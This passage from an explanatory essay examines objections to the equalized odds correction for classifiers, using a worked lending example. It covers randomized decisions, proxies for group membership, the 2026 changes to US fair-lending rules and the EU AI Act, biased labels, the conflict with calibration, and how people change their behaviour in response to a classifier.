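The lending example shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose better data brought group 1's rates up to group 0's. Without a fairness requirement, the lender would make 300 fewer mistakes per 10,000 applicants. Under equalized odds, it would make 1,000 fewer, because its decisions about group 0 would improve as well. If group 1 made up only 1% of applicants, better data would prevent 10 mistakes without the requirement and still 1,000 with it.

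This is a good argument for a standing requirement that a lender can prepare for, but a weaker one for applying the correction to a finished classifier. Hardt and colleagues advise using post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option, and by then the lender can't respond to the incentive by getting them. The lender also doesn't bear all the harm, since 350 people in group 0 who would have repaid are refused loans. In cancer screening, the patients whose cancers go undetected bear most of it.

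### Decisions that depend on chance

After the correction, two people in group 0 with identical records can get different decisions, while nobody in group 1 faces a draw.

*On Fairness and Calibration* raises this objection to a related method, which withholds information about randomly chosen people. It argues that most practitioners would probably object to random decisions, especially in health care and criminal justice. It also points out that randomization spreads the burden unequally within a group, because a few people bear the full effect of a correction meant to balance averages.

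Tang and Zhang also note that an applicant whose score falls between the lender's two cutoffs could ask the bank to run the model again until it approves the loan. Only the lower cutoff would then matter, and the decisions would in general no longer satisfy equalized odds.

In the lending example, reruns could leave more discrimination than there was before the correction. If everyone in group 0 could try five times, with a 13% chance of reversing a refusal each time, about half of those the base predictor refuses would eventually get a loan. The group's false positive rate would rise to about 0.55 and its true positive rate to about 0.90, while group 1 stayed at 0.2 and 0.7. Discrimination would be about 0.35, up from 0.1 before the correction. The lender can prevent this by drawing once per applicant and storing the result, though people could still apply to another lender.

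Despite these concerns, Tang and Zhang prefer randomized to deterministic predictions for achieving equalized odds. A deterministic rule usually leaves some discrimination however much data the lender has, and a lender who believes the rule is fair may never look for it. When they compared several published methods on real data sets, the randomized correction of Hardt and colleagues came closest to equalized odds, although it did not have the lowest error. They attribute the problems with randomization partly to equalized odds, because it constrains only group averages. They recommend finer criteria when the stakes for individuals are high.

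The base predictor arguably treats similar people differently too, since it refuses a fifth of group 0's repayers and approves the rest. But it bases those refusals on the applicant's record, which the applicant can dispute or try to improve. US lenders must also give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, and a lender that refused someone because of a random draw would have trouble giving a reason.

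### Using the group openly or through proxies

The correction requires each applicant's group at the moment of decision. Many fairness methods avoid this by using the protected attribute only during training. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018), in *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?*, argue that such methods often treat groups differently anyway, through features correlated with the group. These methods also work less well than using the group directly, because they favour or penalize people for traits unrelated to the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a hiring model that is not given applicants' sex uses hair length, which helps long-haired men and hurts short-haired women.

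A new calculation for the lending example shows the same effect. Suppose that 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 have some trait that is unrelated to repayment, and that the lender wants equal opportunity. If the lender cannot use group membership, the correction with the fewest mistakes withdraws a fifth of the approvals given to people with the trait.

| | No correction | Correction using the group | Correction using the trait |
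|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate in group 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.672 |
| True positive rate in group 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.672 |
| Mistakes per 10,000 applicants | 1,800 | 2,050 | 2,222 |

The correction that uses the trait makes more mistakes and leaves repayers in both groups worse off than with no correction. In group 1, which the requirement was meant to help, 42 repayers lose their loans because they have the trait. Equalized odds would be even harder to achieve, because the trait is much less informative about a person than their group is.

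This argument is about accuracy and who gets hurt. It doesn't answer the objection that a lender should never treat two people differently because of their race or sex, whatever the purpose. Someone who holds that view may accept a less accurate correction, or none, but leaving out group membership doesn't necessarily prevent different treatment.

### The law in late 2026

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, generally bars lenders from considering an applicant's race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. An equalized odds correction for race or sex would usually break this rule, even if the lender's only aim were to reduce a gap in error rates between groups.

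For decades, Regulation B also applied an "effects test", better known as disparate impact. Under this test, a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate business justification. Lenders therefore had a legal reason to look for gaps between groups, though not necessarily the gaps that equalized odds measures. Hardt and colleagues describe a version of the idea, the "80% rule", which compares approval rates. The base predictor in the lending example easily passes this rule because it approves 45% of each group.

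The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed the effects test through a final rule, published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, which states that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. It had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

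The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, through which lenders could offer credit to underserved groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, written for consumer lawyers, concludes that for-profit lenders can practically no longer offer them. In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged these programs, as Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*. The programs would not have been well suited to achieving equalized odds anyway, because they extend credit to one group, while the correction in the lending example worsens decisions for the other.

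Opponents are challenging the rule in court, including in a suit before the federal court for the District of Columbia. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes another suit, which the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the statute. If they reject it, lenders will again have a federal reason under ECOA to reduce unjustified gaps, but that alone would not allow them to use race or sex in individual decisions to do so.

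European law separates correcting bias from deciding by group in a different way. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, but only under safeguards and where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a broader permission that would also cover other AI systems. Processing this data would help a lender estimate the rates in each group. EU equality law, which bans direct discrimination in access to services, governs whether the lender may then apply different approval rules to different ethnic groups.

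### Trusting the recorded label

Even a lawful correction depends on the quality of the labels. Hardt and colleagues warn that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased, while Tang and Zhang state that they assume it isn't. In their example of a music school, a model might predict the admission committee's decisions equally well for every group even if the committee judged applicants unfairly. The COMPAS figures have a similar weakness because ProPublica identified reoffenders by their later arrests, and the police do not catch every offender and may not catch the same share in each group.

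Biased labels can make the correction create discrimination where there was none. Suppose that half of each group would repay and that the base predictor has a false positive rate of 0.1 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups, so equalized odds holds. Suppose also that a fifth of group 1's repayers are wrongly recorded as defaulters. Out of every 100 people in group 1, 60 are then recorded as defaulters, of whom 10 actually repaid. The predictor approved 5 of the 50 real defaulters and 8 of the 10 mislabelled repayers, so the group's measured false positive rate is 13/60, or about 0.217. The correction raises group 0's false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.217 to match. This removes the discrimination measured from the records but raises the real discrimination from 0 to about 0.117.

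### The conflict with calibration

Equalized odds also conflicts with calibration within each group. If a score is calibrated in one group but not in another, the same score corresponds to different probabilities in the two groups. *On Fairness and Calibration* warns that this would give a judge who uses risk scores a reason to consider a defendant's race.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that when the share of positives differs between groups, only a perfect predictor can satisfy both calibration and equalized odds. *On Fairness and Calibration* gives a short geometric proof, which also works as algebra. Let q be the share of a group that would repay, x the average score of its defaulters, and z the average amount by which its repayers score below 1. These two averages extend the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of repayers refused) to scores.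 If the score is calibrated, the group's average score must equal q, so

q(1 − z) + (1 − q)x = q, and therefore (1 − q)x = qz.

Equalized odds requires x and z to be the same in both groups. If q differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only when x and z are zero, which means every prediction is certain and correct.

Yes-or-no decisions have a similar problem. The lender in the earlier example satisfies equalized odds, and 70% of one group and 50% of the other would repay. About 95% of the approved applicants in the first group repay, compared with 89% in the second, so an approval is weaker evidence of repayment in the second group.

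*On Fairness and Calibration* studies a compromise that keeps the score calibrated and equalizes only one error rate, or one weighted sum of the two, across groups. The best method replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-served group with that group's average score. This closes the gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group, without improving them for the other group, but the paper shows that no calibrated alternative has lower error.

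The results on real data were discouraging. On the Adult income data, equalizing the false negative rates of men and women while preserving calibration widened the gap in false positive rates. On COMPAS, the compromise was impossible, because matching the false positive rate for Black defendants would have required a score for white defendants that was worse than giving them all the same number. The compromise worked well only on a heart disease data set, where the two age groups already had nearly equal costs. The paper suggests choosing either calibration or equalized odds. Calibration matters more to a lender that uses the score to set interest rates, and equalized odds to one that uses it only to decide who gets a loan.

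### Two situations with the same statistics

A lender who trusts its labels still has to decide whether a gap is unfair. It cannot do so from statistics alone, as Hardt and colleagues show with two statistically identical situations. Both have two equally large groups, coded A = 1 and A = −1, and about 88% of the first group and 12% of the second have positive labels.

In the first situation, each person has a record, such as past financial activity, that depends on whether they would repay but is otherwise unrelated to their group. The most accurate score is the record plus A, while the best score under equalized odds is the record alone.

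In the second, the chance of repaying depends only on a person's wealth, and one group is wealthier. The most accurate score is wealth alone. The best score under equalized odds is wealth minus A, so it penalizes members of the wealthier group for belonging to it.

Two people, one from each group, both get 0.5 from the most accurate score, and each has a 73% chance of repaying. Under equalized odds, the person from the first group scores −0.5 and the other scores 1.5. In the first situation, these corrected scores are their own records, and the correction removes an advantage that one of them got from group membership. In the second, the two people are equally wealthy, and the correction gives them different scores only because of their group.

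Seeing the features doesn't help much in telling the two situations apart unless the lender also knows what they mean or how they cause repayment. Hardt and colleagues still defend the correction in the second situation, as a form of affirmative action that moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the lender. That is a moral argument, and the correction needs it even when disc(h) is low.

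### When people respond to the classifier

All of these results, including Lemma 4, treat the share of people who would repay as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop this assumption. In their model, each person decides whether to comply with some requirement, such as paying taxes, before the classifier judges them. Complying has a private cost, and a favourable decision is worth an amount r, which they call the stakes. Since compliance raises the chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, a person complies if

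cost ≤ r × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

An institution can avoid the conflict between equalized odds and equally informative decisions by making compliance equally common in every group. It first equalizes the error rates with a randomized correction, then changes what people gain or lose from its decisions. In one example, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply without any incentive. Rewarding only the second group for favourable decisions raises its compliance to 50%. The error rates then match and a favourable decision is equally good evidence of compliance in both groups, but only the second group is rewarded for it.

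When compliance is systematically harder for one group, Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable. In other cases the stakes can be equal, but sometimes only if they penalize compliance. In one of their examples, this lowers compliance from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both. Their model applies to behaviour that people can still change, so it doesn't cover a medical diagnosis or a past crime.

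By the same reasoning, the lender's correction may have a side effect. In group 0, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 0.7 before the correction and by 0.5 after it, so good financial habits improve a person's chance of a loan by less. Suppose that the cost of these habits is spread evenly across the group between 0 and 1.4 times the value of a loan, and that everyone who keeps them up repays. The number of repayers among the 7,000 people in group 0 would then fall from 3,500 to 2,500. The group's error would be about 0.236, lower than the 0.25 that the lender expected, because the corrected predictor errs less often on defaulters than on repayers. A lender that monitored only its error would see this lower figure and miss the fall in repayment.
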